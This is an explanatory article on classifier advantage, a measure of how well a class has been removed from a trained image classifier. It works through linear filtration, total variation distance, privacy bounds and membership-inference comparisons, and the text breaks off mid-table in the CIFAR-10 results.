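# Classifier Advantage as a Test of Whether a Neural Network Has Unlearned a Class

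## What it means to remove a class from a trained network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model already trained on them. Classifier advantage is one measure of unlearning, used when the unwanted data make up a whole class, such as every picture of an automobile or every photograph of one person. It expresses how well a separate classifier can tell the altered network from networks trained without that class. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) proposed the measure in *Machine Unlearning*, together with a fast method for removing classes from image classifiers.

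A developer can always remove a class by leaving its data out and retraining the network from the beginning. For a large network, this takes a lot of computation, and requests for deletion may arrive at any time. Editing the trained network takes less computation but is harder to get right. Under most popular learning algorithms, every training example can affect every parameter, so no block of weights is used only for automobiles.

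### Why anyone would remove a whole class

The usual motive is legal. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a person require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on certain grounds. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EDPB, the board on which Europe's data-protection authorities sit, lists six grounds, including withdrawn consent, and five exceptions. People exercise this right more often than most other data rights. How far it applies to trained models is less settled, and Baumhauer and colleagues leave it to legal scholars to decide whether their method would satisfy it.

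Most erasure requests concern a few records scattered among many, but in a face recogniser with one output per person, all the developer's data on one individual forms a single class, so forgetting that person means removing the class. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) describes a network trained to name 200 people from 400 photographs of each. The experimenters then removed one person, whose photographs made up 0.5 per cent of the 80,000 training images.

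Many face recognisers have no fixed list of people. They turn each photograph into a vector and declare a match when two vectors are close enough, so they can match photographs of people who were never in their training data. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining such a system without someone's pictures may therefore leave that person as recognisable as before. Removal here means removing what the network learned from the data, and the network may still work on similar images afterwards.

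### From image to logits to label

The classifiers in question have two parts. The first, feature extraction, turns an image x into a list of p numbers, the features f(x). In a deep network this is every layer except the last. The second part is linear: a matrix W with one row for each of the k classes. Multiplying the two gives the output,

h(x) = W · f(x),

which is a list of k scores called logits, one per class. (A constant added to each score changes nothing of substance in what follows.) The row of W that produces a class's logit, together with the logit itself, is that class's output unit.

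Logits can be any real numbers. To read them as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

σᵢ(ℓ) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts the class with the largest probability. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The probabilities therefore don't show the overall level of the logits, so an auditor who can read the logits has slightly more information than one who sees only the probabilities.

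Training adjusts the numbers in f and W until the network gives high probability to the correct label on the training images. These numbers start at random values, and the images usually arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small networks of one design on the full training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged 68.1 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points, and networks with equal accuracy can still classify individual pictures differently. A training procedure is therefore better thought of as drawing one network from a probability distribution over possible networks than as computing a unique network for a dataset.

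### The original, the unlearned and the reference model

Any audit of class removal involves three kinds of model. The original model is trained on all the data. The unlearned model is the original model after an unlearning procedure. The reference model is trained from scratch on the data without the removed class, so it never saw that class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) report in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that the field widely treats such retraining as the "gold standard".

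Because training is random, there is no single reference model for the unlearned one to match. The comparison has to be between distributions, which take into account how likely a network is to result from retraining without the deleted data. Baumhauer and colleagues show that it is not enough to require that the unlearned model *could* have come from such retraining, because every network meets that requirement. A computer stores a network as a finite string of digits, and anyone could guess any such string without looking at data.

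### Unlearning and weak unlearning

Let D be the full training set, C the set of removed classes and D′ the training set without those classes. Let A be the algorithm that trains the original model, which has k outputs, and A′ the algorithm that trains reference models, which have k − |C| outputs, one for each remaining class. Let R be the unlearning procedure, which turns a network with k outputs into one with k − |C|. Baumhauer and colleagues give two definitions.

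R *unlearns* C, with respect to A, A′ and D, if the random networks R(A(D)) and A′(D′) have the same distribution over networks with k − |C| outputs.

*Weak unlearning* compares the logits of the unlearned model h₀ = R(A(D)) and the reference model h₁ = A′(D′) on a random input X from the distribution that generates the data. R weakly unlearns C, with respect to A, A′ and D, if the logits h₀(X) and h₁(X) have the same distribution over lists of k − |C| real numbers.

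The first definition compares whole networks, including their weights, while the second compares only their outputs. In the second, X ranges over every kind of image, including images of the removed class, so a procedure has to produce the right logits on automobiles as well as on the nine remaining classes. Both definitions depend on the training recipe A′, so changing A′ changes the standard.

Unlearning implies weak unlearning. Baumhauer and colleagues state this without proof, but the argument is short. For any set E of possible logit lists and any fixed network h, let q(h) be the probability that h produces logits in E on a random input. The input X is drawn independently of training, so the probability that h₀(X) falls in E is the average of q over the distribution of h₀, and likewise for h₁. If h₀ and h₁ have the same distribution, these averages are equal. Since this holds for every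 E, h₀(X) and h₁(X) have the same distribution. The converse fails because two networks can agree on every output but differ in their inner layers.

Baumhauer and colleagues settle for the weaker definition because nobody understands well how a neural network stores what it has learned, so a procedure that reproduces the right distribution over weights may be unattainable. *Machine unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2022), the journal version of the paper, ties each definition to a kind of adversary. Only strong unlearning is a suitable standard against a white-box adversary, who knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. If the adversary is black-box and can read at most the logits, weak unlearning is the appropriate goal.

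Real procedures satisfy neither definition exactly. Baumhauer and colleagues call a procedure good when it brings the two distributions close under some measure of difference, but this criterion does not specify which measure to use.

### Why zero accuracy on the removed class proves little

The most obvious check is to show the unlearned model test images of the removed class and count how many it labels correctly. Papers on class removal routinely report this number, but a developer can reduce it to zero in one step by deleting the class's output unit. Without that unit's row in W, the network cannot output "automobile", yet every weight in the feature extraction is unchanged. Baumhauer and colleagues call this deletion the naive method and use it as the baseline that a serious procedure should beat.

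Reference models also score zero on the removed class, because they never give its label, so this score cannot separate the best removal methods from the crudest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the reference model and a network fine-tuned on the removed images with random labels both had 0.00 per cent accuracy on that class. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods of removing a class from small networks, using the digit 3 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a class in the similar Fashion-MNIST. Almost all the methods, including output-unit deletion, reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0.6 per cent or below.

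High accuracy on the removed class shows that removal failed, but even an accuracy of zero does not establish that it succeeded. When Gao and colleagues merely continued training the original model on the nine remaining classes, it still labelled 47.67 per cent of the removed class's images correctly, so the class had clearly not been removed.

Deleting the output unit leaves traces in the predictions. *NOVO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for vision transformers (a type of image network), tested this deletion with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether given images were in its training data. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, the attack's mean score was 97 after the output weights were deleted, compared with 2.1 for the proposed method. The paper attributes the high score to the network's remaining probabilities, which were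 still spread over the classes in the way typical of images it had trained on.

### What a reference model does with a class it never saw

A reference model trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles has nine labels: airplane, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. When given an image of an automobile, it must still distribute its probability among these labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that such models mostly classify automobiles as trucks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the same pattern, with a small share of automobiles classified as ships.

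To measure the resemblance, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a truck detector. They recorded the truck logit that a reference model gave to each test image of the nine remaining classes, then trained a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other classes by that logit alone. When applied to automobiles, the detector accepted 90.1 per cent of them, averaged over three reference models. This is the share of automobiles whose truck logit resembles a real truck's, which may differ from the share for which "truck" was the top label. Other classes have near neighbours too. With the digit 8 removed from MNIST, a detector for 3s accepted 74.6 per cent of the 8s, and with beavers removed from CIFAR-100, a detector for shrews accepted 74.9 per cent of the beavers. A removed class does not always resemble just one other class. Reference models trained without frogs divide frog images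 among a few of the remaining labels.

The pattern also explains why deleting an output unit imitates retraining poorly. In an invented example, the original model gives an automobile picture a probability of 0.96 for automobile, 0.02 for truck, 0.01 for ship and 0.01 for the other seven classes together. If the automobile logit is deleted and softmax is applied to the rest, each remaining probability is divided by 1 − 0.96, so truck rises to 0.5 and ship to 0.25. Deletion exactly preserves the proportions among the remaining classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared probabilities rescaled this way with those of a model retrained without automobiles, and the retrained model gave trucks a much larger share.

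The difference comes from training. Each time the original model trained on an automobile, the update raised the automobile logit and lowered all the others, including the truck logit, so the network learned to separate the two classes. A reference model never trained on automobiles, so its truck logit responds more strongly to wheels and windscreens. Deleting the automobile output unit from the original model does not reverse the lowering of its truck logit.

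Making the unlearned model guess evenly would not help either. A network that divided automobile images equally among the nine remaining labels would classify about 11 per cent of them as trucks, and anyone who had seen the predictions of a few reference models would immediately be able to tell it apart from them.

An auditor therefore needs to test whether a network's predictions look like those of a model that never saw an automobile, and learns little from testing whether the network still recognises automobiles. Baumhauer and colleagues trained a binary classifier to distinguish between predictions from the two kinds of model. Their score is twice the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, minus one.

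## Classifier advantage: the definition and what a score means

The score comes from a guessing game. An auditor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, an unlearned model classifies a random test image, and if it lands tails, a reference model does. The auditor's binary classifier, called the distinguishing classifier from here on, receives only the prediction statistics, such as the logits for the remaining classes, and guesses which kind of model produced them. Baumhauer and colleagues define its classifier advantage as

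advantage = 2 × (accuracy − ½) = 2 × accuracy − 1,

where accuracy is the probability of a correct guess. Random guessing has an accuracy of ½ and so an advantage of 0. A classifier that is always right has an advantage of 1, and one that is right three times in four has 0.5.

By this definition, each round of the game uses a newly trained network and a new image. The score therefore describes an unlearning procedure across many networks, not any single network.

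### True positives minus false positives

Let P be the distribution of prediction statistics from unlearned models, and Q the distribution from reference models. A distinguishing classifier divides all possible predictions into those on which it guesses "unlearned" and those on which it guesses "reference". Call the "unlearned" region S. The true positive rate is P(S), the share of unlearned models' predictions that the classifier identifies correctly. The false positive rate is Q(S), the share of reference models' predictions that it wrongly attributes to unlearned models. Since the coin is fair,

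accuracy = ½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves

advantage = P(S) − Q(S) = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 predictions from each kind of model, and the classifier labels 800 of the unlearned models' predictions and 300 of the reference models' predictions "unlearned". It is correct on 800 + 700 = 1,500 of the 2,000 predictions, so its accuracy is 0.75. Both formulas give an advantage of 0.5.

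The accuracy formula works only on balanced data. If 900 of 1,000 predictions came from unlearned models, a classifier that always answered "unlearned" would be 90 per cent accurate, and the formula would give an advantage of 0.8. Its true and false positive rates would both be 1, so their difference would be 0, the correct advantage.

### The best possible classifier

A small invented example shows how well a distinguishing classifier can perform. Suppose the auditor sees only a model's top label for a picture of an automobile and sorts that label into one of three outcomes.

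| Top label | Unlearned models (P) | Reference models (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Ship | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

With three outcomes there are eight possible regions S, so the auditor can check them all. Guessing "unlearned" only on ships gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Adding "anything else" to the region gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Guessing "unlearned" only on trucks gives −0.3, and always making the same guess gives 0. The other three regions give 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The best advantage for any classifier that sees only the label is therefore 0.3, which corresponds to an accuracy of 65 per cent.

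This best advantage always equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. To prove it, let p(u) and q(u) be the probabilities of a prediction u under P and Q. (For continuous predictions such as logits, these are densities, and integrals replace the sums.) For any region S,

P(S) − Q(S) = the sum of p(u) − q(u) over all u in S.

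Including a prediction u in S raises this sum if p(u) > q(u) and lowers it if p(u) < q(u). The sum is therefore largest when S contains exactly the predictions with p(u) > q(u). The Bayes classifier uses this set, written S*, because it always guesses the more probable source.

Total variation distance also includes events that are more likely under Q than under P, but these can't produce a larger gap, because Q(E) − P(E) equals P(not E) − Q(not E) for any event E. The largest gap in either direction is therefore P(S*) − Q(S*), the advantage of the Bayes classifier.

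The distance is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Each distribution sums to 1, so the total of the positive differences and the total of the negative ones are equal in size, and each is half of that sum. In the example, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3.

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity to compare sets of road tests. They define "classifier advantage" as accuracy minus ½, so a reader must double their values to put them on Baumhauer and colleagues' scale.

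The total variation distance between P and Q is zero only if they are the same distribution. By the identity, then, if the prediction statistics are logits, a procedure achieves weak unlearning exactly when the best possible advantage is zero.

### Why a real classifier gives only a lower bound

Nobody knows P and Q for real networks, so the auditor trains a classifier on samples from each, using a standard algorithm such as nearest neighbours. The region S that the classifier learns is one of all possible events, which means the classifier's true advantage can't exceed the total variation distance.

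Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, work out how far short it falls. If a classifier's error rate is r, its advantage is 1 − 2r. If the Bayes classifier's error rate is r*, the total variation distance is 1 − 2r*. Subtracting one from the other gives

shortfall = 2 (r − r*),

or twice the classifier's excess error. In the automobile example, the Bayes classifier errs 35 per cent of the time. The rule that guesses "unlearned" only on ships errs 40 per cent of the time. Its excess error is 0.05 and its advantage of 0.2 is 0.1 too low.

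Leaving sampling error aside, a high score therefore proves that the two distributions differ by at least that much, whereas a low score may mean only that the classifier was poor. Baumhauer and colleagues take a low score as evidence of similarity because they assume their classifier is close to the Bayes classifier. They add that a reader who rejects this assumption can still use the score to rank unlearning procedures. That ranking also requires an assumption, because the classifier can underestimate the distance by different amounts for different procedures. If two procedures have true distances of 0.5 and 0.4, and the classifier underestimates the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, the measured scores are 0.2 and 0.3, and the worse procedure looks better.

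The choice of prediction statistics can also lower the score. An auditor can compute the top label from the logits but not the reverse, so the total variation distance between labels is at most the distance between logits, and usually less. Similarly, for membership inference, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks improved substantially when they modelled logits instead of probabilities.

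### Scores below zero

An auditor must measure the classifier's accuracy on predictions it did not train on. A nearest-neighbour classifier tested on its own training data would find an exact copy of each prediction and score 1, even if P and Q were identical. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a general procedure for comparing any two distributions, in which the auditor pools the samples, labels each with its source, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal, that accuracy should be near chance.

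If P and Q are equal, every classifier has a true advantage of exactly zero, but the measured advantage can be positive or negative by chance. This variation is larger on small test sets. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* describes a classifier with an average accuracy of 61 per cent, which is an advantage of 0.22. Its accuracy ranged from 35 to 95 per cent on test sets of 20 cases (advantages of −0.30 to 0.90) and from 51 to 79 per cent on test sets of 100 (0.02 to 0.58).

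Reversing every guess would turn a score of −0.30 into 0.30, but this is legitimate only if the classifier's training data gives a reason for it. In *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability*, some classifiers did worse than chance on test data although their accuracy on the training data was well above one half, so nobody could have known to reverse them without first seeing the test answers. The paper treats such results as an absence of skill, and a negative classifier advantage should be read the same way.

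Lu and colleagues replace negative scores with zero, which keeps the score within the range of a distance but biases averages upwards. For example, repeated measurements of 0.02 and −0.02 average to 0, but after the replacement they average to 0.01. A measured score can also exceed the true total variation distance by chance, so it needs a confidence interval. The lower bound is guaranteed only for the score computed from the classifier's true accuracy.

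### From a score to ε and δ

Theoretical work on unlearning usually expresses its guarantees with two numbers. Distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ.

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small exception to that limit. If both are zero, P and Q are identical. The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for training algorithms that compares models trained on two datasets differing in a single entry. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives the version for unlearning, which compares the distribution of unlearned networks with that of retrained ones.

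Any such guarantee puts a ceiling on classifier advantage. Let t = P(S) be a classifier's true positive rate and f = Q(S) its false positive rate. The inequality on the left gives

t ≤ e^ε f + δ.

Applying the inequality on the right to the opposite event, "the classifier guesses 'reference'", gives

1 − f ≤ e^ε (1 − t) + δ.

Adding the two and writing a for the advantage t − f gives

1 + a ≤ e^ε (1 − a) + 2δ,

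which rearranges to

a ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved this bound for attacks on differentially private models. The algebra doesn't depend on the privacy setting, so the bound holds for any two distributions that satisfy the definition.

An auditor can also run the formula backwards, from a score to the smallest ε compatible with it. With δ = 0,

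ε ≥ ln((1 + a) / (1 − a)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the classifier's accuracy divided by its error rate. On images of the removed class, Baumhauer and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.609 after deleting the output unit, which means the classifier was right about 4.1 times for every error. After linear filtration, the method they propose, the advantage was 0.146, or about 1.3 correct answers for every error. If these were the true population values, they would imply an ε of at least 1.41 for deletion and 0.29 for filtration. Setting δ to zero makes little difference when δ is tiny, and Humphries and colleagues note that people typically choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of training examples.

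Older bounds give a lower minimum ε for the same score. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that, with δ = 0, advantage is at most e^ε − 1, so a score of 0.609 implies only that ε is at least 0.48. A later bound of 1 − e^(−ε), also for δ = 0, raises this minimum to 0.94. The advantage alone cannot raise it above 1.41, because some distributions exactly reach the bound that gives 1.41, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out. For example, suppose P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.2 and 0.8. No probability changes by more than a factor of 4, so e^ε = 4, and the best advantage is 0.6 = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1).

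The conversion gives a minimum for ε, and the true value can be far higher. For example, two cases can have the same total variation distance of 0.146, and so the same classifier advantage, but very different values of ε. In the first, every prediction is slightly more likely under one source than the other, with probabilities of 0.573 and 0.427 under P and the reverse under Q. Here ε is 0.29. In the second, 14.6 per cent of the unlearned models' predictions have a form that reference models never produce, and the remaining predictions carry no information about their source. No finite ε then works with δ = 0, because the ratio of that form's probabilities under the two sources is infinite. A total variation distance of 0.146 does guarantee indistinguishability with ε = 0 and δ = 0.146, because no event's probability differs by more than 0.146 between P and Q.

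*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) tests the definition more directly, using the largest value of P(S) − e^ε Q(S) over all events S. When ε is zero, this value is the total variation distance, and the tests detected a difference from retraining for every approximate unlearning method the paper examined.

A guarantee that holds for whole networks also holds for their predictions on test images, by the same averaging argument that shows unlearning implies weak unlearning. An advantage of 0.609 on those predictions would therefore rule out any ε below 1.41 for the networks themselves, again with δ = 0.

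### One score for each class

In their experiments, Baumhauer and colleagues trained a separate distinguishing classifier on the predictions for each class of image. A network's output depends far more on what is in the image than on how it was trained, so a single classifier for all ten classes would have to detect small differences between kinds of model among large differences between kinds of image. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had split their attack by class for the same reason.

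Pooling the classes can hide a difference completely. Suppose reference models label cats and dogs correctly, while unlearned models label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, both kinds of model output each label half the time, so a classifier given only these predicted labels has an advantage of 0. Separate classifiers for cat pictures and dog pictures each have an advantage of 1.

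The total variation distance between pooled predictions is at most the average of the distances within each class, weighted by class frequency, because a pooled classifier must use one region S for every image, while separate classifiers can use a different region for each class. Scoring by class is therefore stricter than the definition of weak unlearning, which compares pooled logits. Testing each input separately would be stricter still.

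After splitting the scores, an auditor shouldn't average them back together. The following advantages come from Baumhauer and colleagues' networks trained on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the removed class.

| Images | Output-unit deletion | Linear filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Removed class | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| Nine remaining classes | 0.115 | 0.148 |
| Average over all ten | 0.164 | 0.148 |

The average advantage is (0.609 + 9 × 0.115) / 10 for deletion and (0.146 + 9 × 0.148) / 10 for filtration. On the removed class, the advantage was 0.463 lower with filtration than with deletion, a drop of about three-quarters. The average was only 0.017 lower, a drop of about a tenth. The removed class is one of ten, so its improvement lowers the average by only 0.046. Scores on the remaining classes were 0.033 higher with filtration, which adds 0.030 back to the average.

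The problem grows with the number of classes. In a face recogniser with 200 people, an auditor could tell unlearned from reference models perfectly on the removed person's photographs, and this would add only 0.005 to the average. The scores on the remaining classes are still worth reporting in a separate column, since they can show that a procedure has disturbed classes it should have left alone.

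### Membership inference uses the same formula for another question

Membership inference, the task of guessing whether an example was in a model's training data, has a similar score called membership advantage. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* introduced it with a game in which the model's owner trains it once. A coin toss then determines whether the attacker receives an example from the training set or a new one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which. Like classifier advantage, membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In Baumhauer and colleagues' game, however, the coin toss determines which model is used rather than which example.

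Baumhauer and colleagues modelled their experiment on the membership inference attack of Shokri and colleagues. An attacker usually doesn't know which examples a target model was trained on, and so has no labelled data for learning to recognise them. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained shadow models, which imitate the target but use training sets that the attacker chose. The attacker records each shadow model's outputs on examples inside and outside its training set, labels them "in" or "out", trains a binary classifier on them, and then applies it to the target's outputs. On models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent for Google's commercial service and 74 per cent for Amazon's. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, the main benchmark today is the likelihood ratio attack, which compares how probable the target's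 output would be if the example had been in the training data with how probable it would be if it had not.

For class removal, the two questions can have opposite answers. Baumhauer and colleagues computed their scores from test images, which none of their networks had trained on. A perfect membership attack would have classified every image as a non-member for both unlearned and reference models, yet their distinguishing classifier reached 0.609 on the removed class. Conversely, an original model that has unlearned nothing could generalise so well that it treats training automobiles and new ones identically. Its membership advantage on automobiles would be zero, although it would still recognise them. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which uses membership attacks as one of several measures, warns that results at chance level do not by themselves prove successful unlearning.

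Humphries and colleagues discuss a variant that is closer to classifier advantage. In it, a coin flip determines which of two examples goes into the training set, and therefore which model is trained. They object that this is unrealistic for privacy attacks, because a real attacker faces one finished model and membership is a property of the example. The objection is weaker for an audit of an unlearning procedure, because the auditor can train many models of both kinds.

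Research on membership inference has also moved away from advantage as a summary. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports a recent consensus in favour of measuring the true positive rate at an extremely low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Attacks with the same advantage can differ in how often their claims of membership are right. Suppose that one candidate in ten is a member. An attack with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has an advantage of 0.5, but only 40 per cent of its claims are right. An attack with rates of 0.5 and 0 has the same advantage, and all its claims are right. Similarly, a classifier advantage of 0.146 doesn't show whether an auditor could identify any of the unlearned models' predictions with certainty.

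A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a measure labeled "MIA" with the subscript "adv", in which a classifier separates examples that the model was supposed to forget from held-out test examples. Despite its label, the measure does not compare unlearned models with reference models.

### The unlearning sample inference game

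Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, try to improve membership scores as a measure of unlearning. They object that no fixed score marks perfect unlearning. Retraining removes data perfectly, but an ordinary membership attack does not necessarily give it the best score. In their CIFAR-10 experiments without differential privacy, they scored models by one minus the area under the attack's curve, where 0.5 means guessing and lower values mean the attack succeeds more often. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.380. All six approximate unlearning methods scored lower, between 0.244 and 0.325, so on this measure they looked worse than doing nothing.

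Their replacement is the unlearning sample inference game. It begins by randomly splitting a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies the unlearning procedure to the forget set. A secret coin flip determines whether the adversary receives examples from the forget set or from the test set, which was not used in training or unlearning. The adversary can query the unlearned model and must guess which set the examples came from.

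For each split, Tu and colleagues take the probability that the adversary gives a particular answer on examples from the forget set and subtract the probability that it gives the same answer on examples from the test set. The adversary's advantage is the absolute value of the average of these differences over all possible splits. Unlearning quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best adversary.

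Averaging over splits gives retraining a score of exactly zero. Each split can be paired with another in which the forget set and the test set are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so the distribution of retrained models is also the same. Suppose the adversary labels 70 per cent of the examples in batch G and 50 per cent of those in batch H as "forget", perhaps because the pictures in G are easier to classify. When G is the forget set and H the test set, the difference is 0.2. An evaluation on this split alone would give a score of 0.2, even though the model was trained on neither batch. After the swap, the difference is −0.2, and the two cancel. Every split has such a partner, so every adversary has zero advantage against retraining.

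Running through all the splits is impractical, so Tu and colleagues also propose a SWAP test, which uses one split and its partner and keeps the adversary's advantage against retraining at exactly zero. They prove that an adversary can reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining if the test instead uses two overlapping splits picked at random. Either way, the evaluation needs models for more than one split, a requirement that *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) cites as a difference from its own method.

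Like classifier advantage, the practical score is limited by how strong the attack is. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, retraining had a measured quality of at least 0.993, but the model that had unlearned nothing had a quality of 0.587. They attribute the latter score partly to the weakness of existing attacks.

The game also has a guarantee in terms of ε and δ. If an unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining, the adversary's advantage is at most

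2 (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

twice the ceiling on classifier advantage. The factor of two has a simple explanation. Replacing the unlearned model with a retrained one can change the adversary's answers on forget examples by at most the single ceiling, and its answers on test examples by the same amount. Against the retrained model, the average difference between the two is zero.

Tu and colleagues state that their theory does not cover removing a whole class. Their proof relies on uniformly random splits, in which any example is as likely to land in the forget set as in the test set. If the forget set consists of all the automobiles and the test set is a mixture of other classes, the adversary can win from the images alone, so retraining would no longer score zero. In Baumhauer and colleagues' game, unlearned and reference models classify the same test images, so the images give no clue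 to which kind of model produced a prediction.

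## The original audit of linear filtration, step by step

Baumhauer and colleagues devised classifier advantage to test their removal method, linear filtration. The method leaves the feature extraction unchanged and replaces the last layer, W, with a slightly smaller matrix. It needs no further training. The developer runs some images of each class through the original model, averages the logits and inverts one small matrix.

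### Building the filter

Number the classes from 0 to k − 1, and let class 0 be the one to remove. Let aⱼ be the original model's average logits on images of class j, written as a column of k numbers. Side by side, these columns form a square matrix:

A = (a₀ | a₁ | … | aₖ₋₁).

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the removed class was airplanes, so a₀ contained the average logit for each class (airplane, automobile and so on) across pictures of airplanes.

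The developer then specifies what the averages should be after removal. For each remaining class, this is the old average without its first entry, the logit for class 0. Let π be the operation that drops the first entry. For the removed class, the developer chooses a new list z of k − 1 numbers, called the replacement vector here. These columns form a second matrix:

B = (z | π(a₁) | … | π(aₖ₋₁)).

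The filter is the matrix that turns each column of A into the matching column of B:

F = B A⁻¹.

Multiplying an image's k logits by F gives k − 1 new logits. The original logits are W · f(x), so the filtered logits are F · W · f(x). The developer can therefore compute F · W once, store it as the new last layer, and delete W. Baumhauer and colleagues consider this important because the developer may no longer be allowed to keep the original classifier.

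A small invented example makes the choice of z concrete. Suppose a network has three classes with average logits

a₀ = (6, −1, −3), a₁ = (0, 6, 0), a₂ = (0, 0, 6).

Baumhauer and colleagues compare four replacement vectors.

| Variant | Replacement vector z | z in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | π(a₀), the old average without its first entry | (−1, −3) |
| Normalization | π(a₀) plus one constant | (4, 2) |
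| Randomization | independent draws from a standard normal distribution | different each time |
| Zeroing | all zeros | (0, 0) |

With the naive choice, F only drops the first logit, so this variant is the output-unit deletion described earlier.

Normalization is the variant that Baumhauer and colleagues recommend. They assume that the entries of π(a₀) have natural proportions, because they show which remaining classes the removed one resembles, but expect all of them to be too low. The constant raises their mean to the mean of all the entries in π(a₁) to π(aₖ₋₁). In the example, the entries of π(a₀) have a mean of −2. The entries of π(a₁) and π(a₂) are 6, 0, 0 and 6, with a mean of 3. The constant is therefore 5, and z = (−1 + 5, −3 + 5) = (4, 2). Working out B A⁻¹ gives

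F = ( 5/6 1 0 )
  ( 5/6 0 1 ).

This filter adds five-sixths of the removed class's logit to each of the other two.

Almost all the computation goes into estimating A. With ten images per class and ten classes, this takes 100 predictions, whereas retraining takes many passes over the whole training set. Removing a second class at the same time takes one more replacement vector and hardly any extra computation.

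### Two hundred networks

The definition of classifier advantage calls for a newly trained network for every prediction. Baumhauer and colleagues judged this too expensive and reused their networks. For each dataset, they

1. trained 100 original models on all the data and applied the removal method to each;
2. trained 100 reference models without the removed class or classes;
3. ran every test image through all 200 networks and recorded the logits, without applying softmax;
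4. labelled each prediction "seen" or "not seen", according to whether its network had originally trained on the removed class;
5. trained a distinguishing classifier on the predictions of 70 networks of each kind, and measured its accuracy on the predictions of the other 30 of each kind.

They repeated the last step for each class of image. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each classifier was trained on 140,000 predictions and tested on 60,000 new ones. The test predictions came from only 60 networks, and predictions from the same network are not independent. But they split the data by network, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising individual networks from its training data.

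The distinguishing classifiers used three standard algorithms. Nearest neighbours gives a prediction the label of the most similar predictions in its training data. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. AdaBoost adds up many simple rules, each trained with extra weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

The networks were small even for 2020. For MNIST, Baumhauer and colleagues used one hidden layer of 50 units and removed the digit 0. For CIFAR-10, they used two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, whose width p was 64, 256 or 1,024 units. For AT&T Faces, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people, they trained a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, and removed the first four people at once.

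### CIFAR-10: a large drop for the removed class

At width 256, the classifier advantages were as follows.

| Images and algorithm | Output-unit deletion | Normalization | Randomization | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airplanes (removed)** | | | | |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.609 | 0.146 | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| Random forest | 0.457 | 0.110 | 0.579 | 0.566 |
| AdaBoost | 0.590 | 0.093 | 0.582 | 0.575 |
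| **Nine remaining classes** | | | | |
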